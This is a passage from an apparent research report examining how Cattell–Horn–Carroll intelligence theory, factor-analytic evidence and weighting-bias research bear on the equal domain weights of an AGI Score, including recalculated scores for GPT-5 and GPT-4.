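He worked upwards from the correlations in each data set, without specifying in advance which factors he should find. He extracted factors from the tests, then extracted further factors from the correlations among those. The last step, called the Schmid–Leiman transformation, divides each test's loading between the levels. If a test loads λ on a broad ability, and that ability loads γ on the general factor, then

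loading on the general factor = λ × γ

loading on the rest of the broad ability = λ × √(1 − γ²).

*Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) reports a model in which fluid reasoning loads 0.83 on the general factor. In that model, a test that loads 0.8 on fluid reasoning would load 0.66 on the general factor and 0.45 on the part of fluid reasoning independent of the general factor. Squaring these loadings shows that general ability would account for about 44% of the variation in people's scores and the independent part of fluid reasoning for another 20%, so fluid reasoning is partly distinct from general ability. The remaining 36% would come from luck and whatever is peculiar to the test.

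To compare factors across data sets, Carroll distinguished between a factor's order and its stratum. Order is the step of the analysis at which a factor appears, and stratum is how general the ability is. In a study that used only memory tests, the top factor would be memory, but it would still belong in the middle stratum. This distinction let Carroll combine studies that used very different tests, but it also meant he had to use his judgment to assign factors to strata.

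Carroll's eight broad abilities resembled Horn's list, although the two men disagreed about the general factor. Horn thought it was a statistical by-product, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological. According to McGrew, test developers adopted the joint name "Cattell–Horn–Carroll" in 1999 for practical reasons, and both men were annoyed when readers took it to mean they had settled their differences. Their agreement on the broad abilities is more convincing because neither was inclined to give way. It wasn't fully independent, though, because both had advised on the same American test battery, the Woodcock–Johnson.

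Carroll's survey was also a limited test of his theory. Johnson (2005) points out that the survey didn't compare his model with rival models, and *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* argues that he probably extracted too many broad factors.

### Criteria for admitting a broad ability

Adding a few nearly identical tests to a battery can produce a new factor. For example, scores on three slightly different tests of naming flags would correlate strongly, and a researcher could claim to have found a flag-naming ability. Cattell called such factors "bloated specifics". Defenders of the broad level want to exclude them, so they look for evidence beyond factor analysis before adding an ability to the list.

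Schneider, Mayer and Newman propose six criteria for a broad ability. Researchers should be able to describe the range of problems the ability covers and measure it with tests of performance instead of questions about preferences. The ability should develop with age and correlate positively with other abilities, as all the established ones do. Varied tests of it should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of anything else. It should help predict something important beyond what the established abilities predict. Finally, it should be linked to specific brain systems that evolved to help people survive and reproduce, though the criteria don't require it to be heritable.

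The correlations among broad abilities are fairly consistent with this view. Bryan and Mayer (2020) combined results from 60 articles and found an average correlation of 0.52 to 0.66, depending on the statistical model. Two abilities with a correlation in that range share between 27% and 44% of their variation. This overlap suggests that they belong to the same family, but it is much too small for one to stand in for the other.

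Broad abilities also change at different ages. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* summarises studies in which processing speed peaks at about 18 or 19 and then declines, while crystallized knowledge peaks later and holds up for longer. This difference is hard to explain with a single general ability. However, evidence from aging and injury could also be used to defend a much coarser list than one of eight or more abilities. Horn classed reasoning, working memory and processing speed together as "vulnerable" abilities, because all three decline with age, brain injury, intoxication and tiredness.

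Schneider, Mayer and Newman report that many broad abilities explain an extra 2% to 6% of the variation in outcomes beyond what general intelligence explains. This gain is modest, but different abilities matter for different outcomes. McGrew analysed data from 670 people with an average age of 16, using correlations that remove what two measures share with the rest of the battery. Auditory processing was directly linked to reading but not to mathematics, while fluid reasoning was linked more strongly to mathematics (0.42) than to reading (0.22). In a meta-analysis, Zaboski (2018) found that general intelligence and at least one broad ability were substantially related to each area of school achievement.

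The brain evidence is strongest for seeing and hearing, which have their own regions of the cortex, and thin for many other abilities. Cattell thought the best proof that an ability is one thing would be that its parts change together, for example when training one part improves the others. Schneider, Mayer and Newman say most broad abilities still lack direct experimental evidence of this kind. They also know of no theory whose abilities have all passed the prediction test.

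Their evolutionary criterion would also rule out reading and writing as a broad ability, though it is on the CHC list and makes up 10% of the AGI Score. They reject a "digital intelligence" because computers are too recent for natural selection to have produced special brain functions for using them. But writing is only about five thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read. Cattell avoided this problem by treating literacy and numeracy as skills people develop through their environment, separate from the basic capacities of the mind.

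### Separating storage from retrieval

In their 2018 revision of CHC theory, Joel Schneider and McGrew split long-term storage and retrieval into two abilities, learning efficiency (how well a person takes in and keeps new material) and retrieval fluency.

The 2018 revision split a broad ability that had merged memory and learning with retrieval. McGrew traces this change to early signs in Carroll's book, which put memory and learning in one broad ability and retrieval in another. Cattell had also kept memory and retrieval fluency apart.

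McGrew's later work shows why the separation is plausible. In 2003 he and Carroll analysed 46 tests from the third edition of the Woodcock–Johnson, taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19, and in 2022 McGrew followed up with a more formal model. Two tests of learning new associations, one involving names, defined a learning factor, with loadings of 0.48 and 0.44. The two retrieval tests, producing words quickly and naming pictures, didn't load on it. Carroll believed factor analysis was more reliable for showing that two abilities differ than that they are the same, and by that standard this is decent evidence against a single storage-and-retrieval ability.

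The evidence that retrieval fluency is a separate broad ability is weaker. In the same results, both retrieval tests loaded on speed instead, word production at 0.25 and picture naming at 0.43. McGrew's summary lists retrieval fluency among the nine broad abilities that the analyses support, but his table of results has no such factor. In his separate analysis of 670 people, retrieval fluency was also fairly strongly linked to processing speed, at 0.39. He considers two explanations: both may belong to a more general speed ability, or processing speed may be one cause of fluent retrieval. On this evidence, merging the AGI Score's retrieval domain with speed is easier to justify than merging it with storage, and would raise GPT-5's total by about 2.4 points instead of 4.1 (own arithmetic).

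The AGI Score's two memory domains only partly match the revised theory. Hendrycks and colleagues define storage as the capability to keep learning new information, which is close to learning efficiency. The human tests cover both learning in one sitting and remembering later, and people who are good at one are usually good at the other. In Carroll's 2003 analysis of an earlier edition of the Woodcock–Johnson, immediate and delayed recall of names loaded almost equally on the learning factor, at 0.70 and 0.73. The AGI Score instead awards its storage points for recall in a new session.

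The retrieval domain departs further from the theory because Hendrycks and colleagues also give points for avoiding hallucination, and a person can be fluent and often wrong. Checking whether a system makes things up is worthwhile, but including it lowers GPT-5's score in this domain to 40%, from the 67% it would get on the fluency tests alone.

### Why not use fewer abilities, or more?

Defenders of the broad level object that a single general score hides a person's strengths and weaknesses. Kyllonen says the general factor explains 30% to 70% of the variation between people, which leaves a lot unexplained. Two students with the same overall score may need very different help if one has trouble distinguishing speech sounds and the other has trouble with unfamiliar problems. Bryan and Mayer add that testing several broad abilities gives a fairer picture of a person and predicts outcomes better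 than general intelligence alone. But they don't conclude that adding abilities is always better, because each one makes tests and predictions more complicated.

Measurement error is the usual reason for not scoring at the level of narrow abilities. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. If four short tests of narrow abilities each have a reliability of 0.60 and correlate with one another at 0.50, their average has a reliability of 0.84, because much of the luck cancels out.

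The advantage is greater for a profile, which depends on differences between scores. If two scores have the same reliability r and correlate at c, then

reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c).

For two of the narrow tests, this gives (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20, so 80% of the variation in the differences between them would be noise. For two broad averages that correlate at 0.59, the middle of the range Bryan and Mayer found, it gives (0.84 − 0.59) / 0.41 = 0.61. The tests are made up, but they show why a psychologist with two hours to assess a child might trust a profile of eight broad abilities and ignore a profile of seventy narrow ones.

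This is a good reason in a clinic but a weaker one for AI systems, which can answer thousands of questions on a single narrow skill without tiring. An evaluator who wanted reliable scores for seventy abilities could probably get them. The AGI Score gives many narrow skills a single point each, but this scoring choice doesn't limit how many questions a model can be asked about each skill.

### Does the list depend on what researchers test?

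A factor can only show up if a battery includes tests that measure it. Without tests of smell, for example, researchers won't find an olfactory ability. So the increase from eight broad abilities to sixteen might reflect what psychologists decided to test more than how the mind is structured.

Carroll's last analyses give some support to this worry. He found eight broad factors in a set of 16 tests from the Woodcock–Johnson and nine in a larger set of 29. The ninth was a poorly defined language factor that he said needed further research. McGrew thinks it was an early sign of a reading and writing factor, which appeared clearly in the 46-test analysis after the battery gained more tests of spelling, reading and writing. McGrew also lists quantitative knowledge among the newer or less-researched abilities that need more study. Neither reading and writing nor quantitative knowledge was a separate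 ability among Carroll's original eight, yet they correspond to the two domains in which GPT-5 has full marks.

Adding tests can also move the boundary between existing abilities. A test of recognising pictures loaded on visual processing (0.26) in Carroll's 29-test analysis, but on learning (0.23) in the 46-test analysis. McGrew suggests that this happened because the larger set had stronger tests of spatial ability, which made the visual factor more spatial. The picture test could reasonably belong to either factor. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains that tests correlate more strongly when they use the same kind of material, such as words or pictures, but also when they require the same operation, such as memorising or reasoning. The AGI Score defines vision and hearing by their material and working memory by its operation, so a test of remembering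 images could have gone under either vision or working memory.

Some critics also see the Woodcock–Johnson evidence as circular, because the battery's developers used the theory to design the tests and then used the results to support the theory. A battery designed around a list of abilities would be expected to produce about this result, with sixteen tests yielding eight factors, two tests per factor. McGrew, who worked on the battery, accepts that the criticism was partly valid in the early years but calls it moot now. He cites a study of more than 3,900 people and six batteries that supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests. This study weakens the criticism, but the theory has shaped most major intelligence tests, so other batteries aren't entirely independent evidence. Carroll's survey answers the criticism better, because researchers had collected its 460 data sets before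 CHC theory existed.

Defenders can also point out that the list of broad abilities grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Going from 16 tests to 46 raised the count from eight to nine in Carroll's analysis and to ten in McGrew's, and two of McGrew's ten were kinds of speed that he later merged. If the factors just reflected the tests, one would expect many more. Defenders could also draw on Horn's comparison of Carroll's work to Mendeleev's periodic table. Chemists found more elements as they looked in new places, and this was no reason to think the elements were invented.

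The comparison with chemical elements supports the claim that broad abilities exist better than it supports any particular number of them. Chemists could use atomic numbers to tell where an element was missing and when two samples were the same element, but abilities have no equivalent. Carroll's strata arrange abilities by how general they are, and Schneider, Mayer and Newman concede that breadth is continuous and has "no natural joints to carve". The current count also varies. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* gives CHC theory nine broad abilities, while *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions* gives it sixteen.

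According to *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, some researchers have asked whether there are now "too many intelligences" and have proposed gathering the broad abilities into larger groups. Schneider, Mayer and Newman expect an ability to merge with a closely related one in one study and split in another, and say that the right answer depends on the purpose. This works for a psychologist trying to find out why a child struggles to read, because she can test whichever abilities seem relevant without a complete list, but an equal-weight average requires one.

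## The case that abilities have been divided too finely

Some psychometricians, the researchers who study how to measure mental abilities, think the list of broad abilities is already too long. They accept that some groups of tests belong together, but they argue that commercial intelligence tests report more abilities than the data support. They call this over-factoring and say that CHC theory encourages publishers to do it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2019 reviews for the strengths and limitations of CHC theory, one by John Wasserman and the other by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. Canivez and Youngstrom have both argued elsewhere that test developers claim too many factors.

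### A growing number of factors

Thomas Frazier and Youngstrom argued in the journal *Intelligence* in 2007 that abilities had been divided too finely. They took commercial tests from different periods and compared the number of factors each publisher claimed with the number the data supported. Newer tests claimed more factors, with a correlation of 0.56 between date and number (p = 0.030), and over-factoring had increased in recent tests. Those figures imply a sample of only about 12 to 15 tests (own calculation), so the trend is fairly strong but rests on few cases.

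Frazier and Youngstrom suggested four causes. Theories of intelligence had become more complex, and test publishers wanted to offer clinicians more scores to interpret. Publishers also liked to include minor factors that interest researchers but have little clinical use, and they counted factors by lenient statistical rules. Only the first cause gives any reason to think people have more abilities than psychologists used to believe.

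Their advice was milder than their criticism. Developers could lengthen their batteries so that enough tests measure each additional factor, or clinicians who wanted a brief assessment could use a short battery that measures general ability reliably. This leaves open the possibility that the extra abilities exist but the tests measure them badly.

### How researchers count factors

Frazier and Youngstrom relied mainly on two methods for counting the abilities in a test battery, parallel analysis and minimum average partial. To illustrate how they work, suppose a battery has 14 tests, two for each of seven abilities. Two tests of the same ability correlate at 0.50, and two tests of different abilities correlate at 0.30. The abilities then correlate at 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, which is about the average that Bryan and Mayer found for real broad abilities. All results for this invented battery are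 this report's own calculations. Ideally, a counting method would find all seven abilities.

Horn devised parallel analysis in 1965. The method first redescribes the 14 test scores as 14 uncorrelated dimensions. The first dimension accounts for as much of the variation in scores as any single dimension can, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Each dimension's eigenvalue measures how much variation it accounts for, with one test's variation counted as 1, so the eigenvalues add up to 14. A computer then generates many sets of random scores for the same number of people and tests. Random scores have no real structure, but chance still pushes their first few eigenvalues somewhat above 1. The researcher keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue is larger than the matching one from random data.

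In the invented battery, the first eigenvalue is 5.1, the next six are 0.9 each, and the last seven are 0.5 each. Only the first is large enough to keep under parallel analysis, which therefore finds one factor in a battery that has seven abilities.

The minimum average partial method removes the dimensions one at a time. After each removal, the researcher averages the squared correlations that remain between tests. This average falls while the removed dimensions reflect something many tests share, and rises once they reflect what is peculiar to one or two tests. The researcher keeps the number of dimensions at which the average is lowest. For the invented battery, the average starts at 0.102, falls to 0.013 after one removal, and rises to 0.077 by the seventh, so this method also finds one factor.

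Confirmatory factor analysis, which compares fitted models, gives a different answer. The researcher specifies in advance which tests load on which factors, and a computer finds the loadings that best reproduce the actual correlations. The researcher then compares rival models by how much they leave unexplained, usually with a penalty for complexity. A one-factor model of the invented battery would predict a correlation of about 0.32 for every pair of tests. That is close for the 84 pairs that measure different abilities but 0.18 too low for the seven pairs that measure the same one. In a sample of a thousand people, chance would rarely shift a correlation of 0.50 by more than about 0.05, so the comparison clearly favors the seven-factor model.

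### Why the methods disagree

Parallel analysis and minimum average partial keep a factor if it accounts for enough variation across the whole battery. Confirmatory analysis keeps a factor if leaving it out makes some predicted correlations wrong. Confirmatory analysis can therefore easily keep an ability measured by only two tests when the other two methods drop it.

For parallel analysis, one can work out when this happens. Let each ability have m tests, let r be the correlation between tests of the same ability, and let c be the correlation between tests of different abilities. If every ability is equally related to every other, the eigenvalues that separate the abilities from one another are

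1 + (m − 1)r − mc.

They have to exceed 1 to stand any chance of beating random data. Since the correlation between abilities is c / r, this requires

correlation between abilities < (m − 1) / m.

Parallel analysis can separate broad abilities with two tests each only if the abilities correlate below 0.50, or below 0.67 with three tests each. Bryan and Mayer's average correlations run from 0.52 to 0.66, so parallel analysis would typically miss a real broad ability that had two tests, and three tests would be borderline. In the invented battery, minimum average partial is stricter still and would need five tests of each ability to identify seven factors.

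An early reply to Frazier and Youngstrom made a similar point by simulation. It generated scores on 19 tests from a general factor, seven broad abilities and random error, varying the strength of the general factor. Even when the general factor was only moderate, every rule it tried for counting factors found fewer than seven. The reply concluded that the case for over-factoring was overstated, and its results seem to support that.

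But the critics can fairly reply that confirmatory analysis shows only that two tests share something, not that what they share is a broad ability. Suppose each pair in the invented battery consisted of two near-copies of one test, like the tests of naming flags that Cattell warned about. The table of correlations could be exactly the same, and confirmatory analysis would then favour seven factors just as strongly. In a large sample, almost any resemblance between two tests in wording, format or material will make a simpler model fit worse. Researchers also compare only the models they have thought of, and a test publisher will usually include the one that matches its score report.

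### Four factors or five

The best-known dispute concerns the fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-V), published in 2014. The fourth edition reported four broad scores, for verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The fifth split perceptual reasoning into visual-spatial ability and fluid reasoning, which brought the test closer to CHC theory. The only support for this split in the manual came from confirmatory analyses.

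Canivez, Marley Watkins and Stefan Dombrowski published the missing exploratory analyses in 2016. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher lets every test load on every factor and looks at which groups form. They used all 16 main and secondary tests and the publisher's standardisation sample, the 2,200 children whose scores set the norms. Different rules for choosing the number of factors gave answers from one to four. The four-factor result was the most sensible and was much like the previous edition's, and they found no evidence for a fifth factor.

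The publisher's preferred model of the WISC-V also gives the critics some support, because fluid reasoning loads 1.00 on the general factor. By Carroll's method, the loading of any test on the independent part of fluid reasoning would then be λ × √(1 − 1²) = 0. Fluid reasoning, as the WISC-V measures it, would be the same thing as general intelligence. In the Woodcock–Johnson model that McGrew reports, the loading is 0.83, so fluid reasoning looks partly distinct from general intelligence in that battery.

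Following Canivez and his colleagues, a grader could merge the AGI Score's domains for reasoning and visual processing. GPT-5 averages 55% on the two, close to its overall mean, so its total would rise by only 0.2 points. GPT-4 scored zero on both, so its total would rise by three points to 30% (own arithmetic). This merger, perhaps the best supported among the critics, would therefore barely change GPT-5's apparent distance from AGI, but it would make the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look smaller.

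### Four factors or seven

The gap is wider for the fourth edition of the Woodcock–Johnson. The publisher reports seven broad abilities for its cognitive tests. *Exploratory and hierarchical factor analysis of the WJ-IV Cognitive at school age* (Dombrowski, McGill and Canivez, 2017) reports that the technical manual contains no exploratory or confirmatory factor analysis of the cognitive battery alone. The publisher inferred the battery's structure from analyses of the full set of tests, and the manual gives limited information about those analyses.

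Dombrowski and his co-authors ran exploratory analyses on the publisher's correlation tables for two age groups, 9 to 13 and 14 to 19, and found four factors in each. When they forced the analysis to produce seven, only working memory and processing speed roughly matched the publisher's description. In 2019 Dombrowski and another group of colleagues argued that the companion achievement tests, which cover reading, writing and mathematics, also provide too many scores for clinical use.

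When each of the seven broad scores rests on only two tests, as in the invented battery, methods for counting factors are least reliable, so a finding of four factors doesn't rule out seven abilities. But two tests per ability are also weak evidence for the seven that the publisher claims. Frazier and Youngstrom's advice to lengthen the batteries looks right on either view.

Neither result establishes how many abilities people have in general, because an exploratory analysis can merge only abilities that the battery tests. The WISC-V has no tests of auditory processing, for instance, so finding four factors in it isn't evidence about whether auditory processing should be a separate domain.

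### What a broad score measures

Critics also argue that a broad ability can exist and still have a score that is hardly worth reporting. In the invented battery, for example, general ability accounts for 40% of the variation between people in the average of two tests of one broad ability. The part of the broad ability that is independent of general ability accounts for 27%, and luck and the peculiarities of the two tests account for the remaining 33% (own arithmetic). A psychologist who concludes from a low score that a child has trouble with that particular ability is relying on the smallest of the three shares.

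Canivez and his colleagues found that the general factor accounted for a large part of the variation in WISC-V scores and the four broad factors for small parts. They therefore recommended that clinicians interpret the overall score primarily, if not exclusively.

A common rule of thumb in this literature asks that the independent part of an ability account for at least half of the variation in its score. More tests raise the share, because luck cancels out, but only up to a limit. With m tests,

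independent share = m(1 − φ)r / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where φ is the correlation between abilities and r is again the correlation between tests of the same ability. In the invented battery, the share is 27% with two tests and 32% with four, and it approaches 40% as the number of tests grows. The ceiling is always 1 − φ. No ability that correlates above 0.50 with the others, in this simple set-up, can ever meet the rule, however well a psychologist measures it.

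This weakens the variance argument as an argument about which abilities exist. Defenders of CHC theory expect broad abilities to correlate substantially, and they call something a mental ability only if it correlates positively with the others. A rule that accepts only fairly independent abilities will reject most of the CHC list, whether or not the list is correct. The argument still seems sound as advice to a clinician who has two hours to test one child and must act on the score.

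### Replies from the other side

Ryan McGill, who co-wrote the Woodcock–Johnson study, has also questioned how far tests are over-factored. His conference poster, *Are Contemporary Intelligence Tests Overfactored* (McGill, 2017), compared the factors that statistical criteria supported with those that publishers claimed for several popular tests. He concluded that earlier concern "may have been overstated". A poster abstract is weak evidence, but this one carries some weight because it came from a critic.

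The strongest confirmatory evidence is the six-battery study that McGrew cites against the charge of circularity. It pooled the Woodcock–Johnson with three editions of the WISC and two other batteries. Separate samples had taken different tests, so the researchers needed missing-data methods to analyse them together. Pooling helps with the main weakness of a single battery, which may have only two tests of an ability, while six together may have many more. It also makes it less likely that an ability looks distinct only because its tests are near-copies of each other, although the WISC editions share a good deal of material. Because the analysis was confirmatory, it shows that the CHC grouping fits well but not whether a coarser one would fit nearly as well.

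McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, model tests as points in a network, without a general factor. They link two tests by the correlation that remains after accounting for all the others. In the invented battery, the correlation of 0.50 within a pair becomes a link of 0.34, and the correlation of 0.30 between tests from different pairs becomes a link of 0.04 (own arithmetic). The seven pairs stand out clearly, although parallel analysis finds one factor in the same data.

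They applied this approach to people aged 9 to 19 from the Woodcock–Johnson IV standardisation sample, and the results supported the main CHC broad abilities. Additional analyses pointed to separate learning and retrieval aspects of long-term memory, which gives some support for treating storage and retrieval as separate domains. They object that the critics' usual models credit the general factor with everything the tests have in common before estimating what the broad abilities contribute. The critics' conclusion that broad scores are of "trivial value" results in large part from that order.

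That objection is reasonable, because a statistical general factor may not correspond to anything in the mind. For example, if abilities correlate because they help one another develop, there may be no general ability to remove first. But the network method also can't distinguish a broad ability from a pair of near-copies. And since McGrew and Schneider are testing a theory they helped write, it would help if critics reached the same result.

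### Ten equal shares

If the critics are right, the AGI Score counts some dimensions of human ability more than once. Reasoning and visual processing together make up 20% of the total, but under the four-factor reading of the WISC-V they would be combined and get a single share. On the more radical view that only general ability is worth scoring, all ten domains largely measure the same thing.

There is a lot of truth in this for people. If a psychologist averaged ten abilities that correlate at 0.59, general ability would account for about 94% of the differences between people's averages (own arithmetic). Merging two of the ten would barely change who came out ahead. The overlap that makes broad-ability scores uninformative in a clinic also makes the choice of how finely to divide abilities fairly harmless there. GPT-5's scores vary too much across abilities for that choice to be similarly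 harmless.

The variance argument also concerns differences between people, and an ability can matter a great deal even if people don't differ in it. Nearly every adult can remember tomorrow what a colleague told them today. Adults vary in how well they do this, but if much of that variation goes along with general ability, a psychologist may learn little from a separate memory score. If everyone did it equally well, test designers would have no reason to include it in an intelligence test. A machine that couldn't do it at all would still lack something people rely on constantly. Little independent variation among people is therefore a reason to leave a separate score off a child's report, but not much of a reason to give the ability less weight when scoring a machine.

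The critics' position doesn't lead to a better set of weights either. Someone who merged all the categories into one would still have to decide how much weight to give each of the 47 scored parts.

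## The case that no single level of detail is right

Defenders and critics of the broad-ability level disagree about how many abilities people have, but both expect the evidence to favour one number. On a third view, the right number depends on what the list is for. The fine distinctions that help a psychologist explain a child's reading trouble may be no use to an employer who only wants to know whether software can do the accounts. If this view is right, equal weighting isn't neutral, because the weights are equal only relative to a list that somebody drew up for a particular purpose.

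*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* takes a similar view of AGI as a whole, arguing that leading definitions measure different quantities. It tests this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on human ability profiles or on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

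### Equal weights and the principle of indifference

Under the principle of indifference in probability theory, someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them equal probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues reason similarly about importance when they give each domain an equal weight of 10%.

The economist John Maynard Keynes showed in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that the rule can give contradictory answers. Suppose you have to guess whether a man lives in Great Britain, Ireland or France, and you know nothing about their sizes. The rule gives each place a third of the probability. But if you merge Great Britain and Ireland into a single option, the British Isles, the rule gives France half.

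Long-term memory has the same problem in the AGI Score. Someone with no view about which abilities matter more could give storage and retrieval one share each or give long-term memory a single share, and the two choices would be equally even-handed. The problem is arguably worse for abilities than for countries, because a census would show how many people live in France, but there is no comparable measure of how much storage matters to general intelligence.

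Keynes restricted the rule to possibilities that cannot be divided into others of the same kind. "The British Isles" fails this condition because it divides into Great Britain and Ireland. Applying the restriction to abilities would require a lowest level that nobody could divide further, and there doesn't seem to be one. A tester could split even word fluency into listing words that begin with S and listing words that begin with F.

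Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, argued that the remedy fails even in probability theory. Keynes thought it was safe to treat equal intervals along a line as equally likely. Ramsey objected that analogous cases meet the same conditions but cause trouble, because which intervals are equal depends on the choice of scale. In an example Keynes discusses, we know only that a substance's volume per unit of mass is between 1 and 3. Treating equal intervals of volume as equally likely gives a 50% chance that the volume is below 2. But we could just as well use density, which is 1 divided by the volume and so lies between 1/3 and 1. Treating equal intervals of density as equally likely gives a 50% chance that the volume is below 1.5.

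Making all categories equally broad would not solve the problem, because breadth could mean the number of narrow abilities in a category, the number of everyday tasks that use it, or the amount of variation between people that it explains. Categories that are equal on one of these measures will usually be unequal on the others.

### What people do when a category is split

Even people who choose their own weights tend to be influenced by how finely a list divides things. Decision analysts found this when they asked people to weigh several goals, as in choosing a job by its pay, location and interest. Analysts usually arrange the goals in a value tree, where a broad objective such as pay can branch into attributes like salary and pension.

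Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people trees with the same three objectives but three to six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree. If they had weighted only what they cared about, the number of attributes listed under an objective would not have affected its weight. This splitting bias appeared with several ways of asking for weights, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred weights from judgments of whole options than when people weighted each attribute separately. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

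In five studies published in *Management Science* in 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found a similar effect, which they called partition dependence, in judgments of probability. People's estimates were biased towards giving each event the researchers listed an equal probability, so splitting an event in two raised its total probability. Knowing more about the subject reduced the effect, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Fox and Clemen propose that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little.

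*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* applies the same explanation to weights. In its model, people start by dividing the weight equally within each branching of the tree, then adjust part of the way towards their actual preferences. Suppose someone cares equally about three objectives, but a flat list shows one of them as two attributes, making four entries. Equal division would give the split objective 50% of the weight, full adjustment would give it 33%, and halfway adjustment would give it about 42% (own arithmetic). Equal weighting in the AGI Score is the extreme case, with no adjustment.

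Another possible cause, proposed in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, is that people pay more attention to the order of importance than to the amounts. The paper notes that analysts add to the effect when they rescale the answers to sum to 100%. Suppose someone scores three objectives 100, 90 and 80, which gives the first one 37% of the total. If the analyst splits the first into two attributes and the person, out of habit, still scores in steps of 10, the four entries get 100, 90, 80 and 70, and the two halves together get 56% (own arithmetic). The paper's experiment also found that splitting an attribute can lower its weight, so the bias doesn't always go in one direction.

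Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, which tend towards equal weights even when individuals' weights don't. If half of a group splits the weight between two categories 70 to 30 and the other half splits it 30 to 70, the average is even although nobody thinks the two matter equally. This makes the evidence for a bias in individuals weaker than it first looks. An obvious way to improve the AGI Score, averaging weights from a panel of experts, has the same problem. Experts who disagreed strongly could produce nearly equal average weights, and if the list of categories also influenced each expert, the average would depend on how finely the organisers had divided the list.

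### Whether mechanisms can settle the boundaries

A defender of fixed categories could reply that these experiments test people's judgment and don't settle whether some divisions are real. Philosophers who believe some are real often appeal to mechanisms. Richard Boyd, for example, describes a natural kind as a group of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members of a species resemble one another because they share ancestors and breed together. Reynolds applies this account to general intelligence, which he describes as a cluster of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them together under stress, as when someone whose working memory is failing relies more on what they already know.

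The account seems to provide a rule for dividing abilities. What looks like one ability should be split if two mechanisms produce it, and what look like two abilities should be merged if one mechanism produces both. The philosopher Carl Craver argued in "Mechanisms and Natural Kinds" (2009) that this rule can't settle disputes over splitting and merging by itself, because people's interests affect how they decide which mechanisms matter for defining a kind, when two mechanisms count as the same type, and where one mechanism ends and the next begins.

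Two researchers can agree on all the facts about memory and still disagree on whether to count it as one ability or two, because they describe its mechanism at different levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* notes that learning a skill can be separate from learning facts in people, and some people with amnesia do get better at a task they can't remember practising. A researcher who studies brain regions would probably think this seems a good reason to split memory in two, since damage to one region can impair one kind of learning and spare the other. A researcher who studies how connections between nerve cells strengthen might see much the same process in both kinds and merge them.

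Boyd's position suggests a good reply. He accepted that kinds are relative to the needs of a field of study, but thought they were real because a field's categories succeed only if they fit real causes. A surgeon and a physiotherapist may divide the body differently, but both can still be wrong about where a muscle is attached. Fuzzy boundaries don't make categories unreal either, since biologists can disagree about where one species ends without concluding that species are invented.

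This reply shows that some lists are better than others. "Word fluency and spatial scanning" would be a bad category for almost every purpose, because someone's score on one does little to predict their score on the other once general ability is taken into account. But different kinds of question may still need different lists, so the reply helps the AGI Score only if "how close is this system to AGI?" is definite enough to favour one list, and it doesn't seem to be. The list that best predicts which jobs a system can do might merge abilities that a list for diagnosing its weaknesses keeps apart.

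### Two, five or ten categories from one theory

Researchers who apply CHC theory to AI already choose different lists of abilities for different purposes. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* uses equations to explore how relying on AI might change people's abilities over decades. Studies of ageing track fluid and crystallized intelligence over a lifetime, so two dimensions are enough for the human side of the model. To put GPT-5 on the same two dimensions, the paper groups reasoning, working memory and speed as fluid ability, and knowledge, literacy, mathematics and both kinds of long-term memory as crystallized ability.

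*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* instead assesses claims that AI models explain human thinking, in particular claims about Centaur, a language model trained further on millions of choices people made in psychology experiments. One of the paper's three criteria is generality, measured over five domains. In each domain, a model gets 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none. The sensory and motor domain counts for half of the generality score, on the grounds that having a body is central to human thought, and the other four domains share the rest.

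The table shows how much each ability counts under the three schemes (own arithmetic from the published formulas).

| Ability | Ten domains (AGI Score) | Two dimensions | Five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 10% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Mathematics | 10% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing | 20% | 20% | 12.5%, shared with hearing |
| Hearing | 10% | 0% | Shares the 12.5% above |
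| Working memory | 10% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Speed | 10% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vision | 10% | 0% | 12.5%, plus part of the 50% below |
| Touch, smell and bodily movement | 0% | 0% | 50%, shared with vision |

Memory and speed make up 40% of the AGI Score and over half of the two-dimension score. They don't count toward the generality score in LAPITHS, which covers them under a separate criterion. A system that fully covered the four other domains but had no senses or movement would score 50% for generality, or 80% if the five domains counted equally. Each choice makes some sense for its purpose. A model of how people age doesn't need hearing as a separate variable, and a researcher who thinks the body shapes thought has reason to count movement. But CHC theory alone doesn't establish which scheme measures the distance to AGI.

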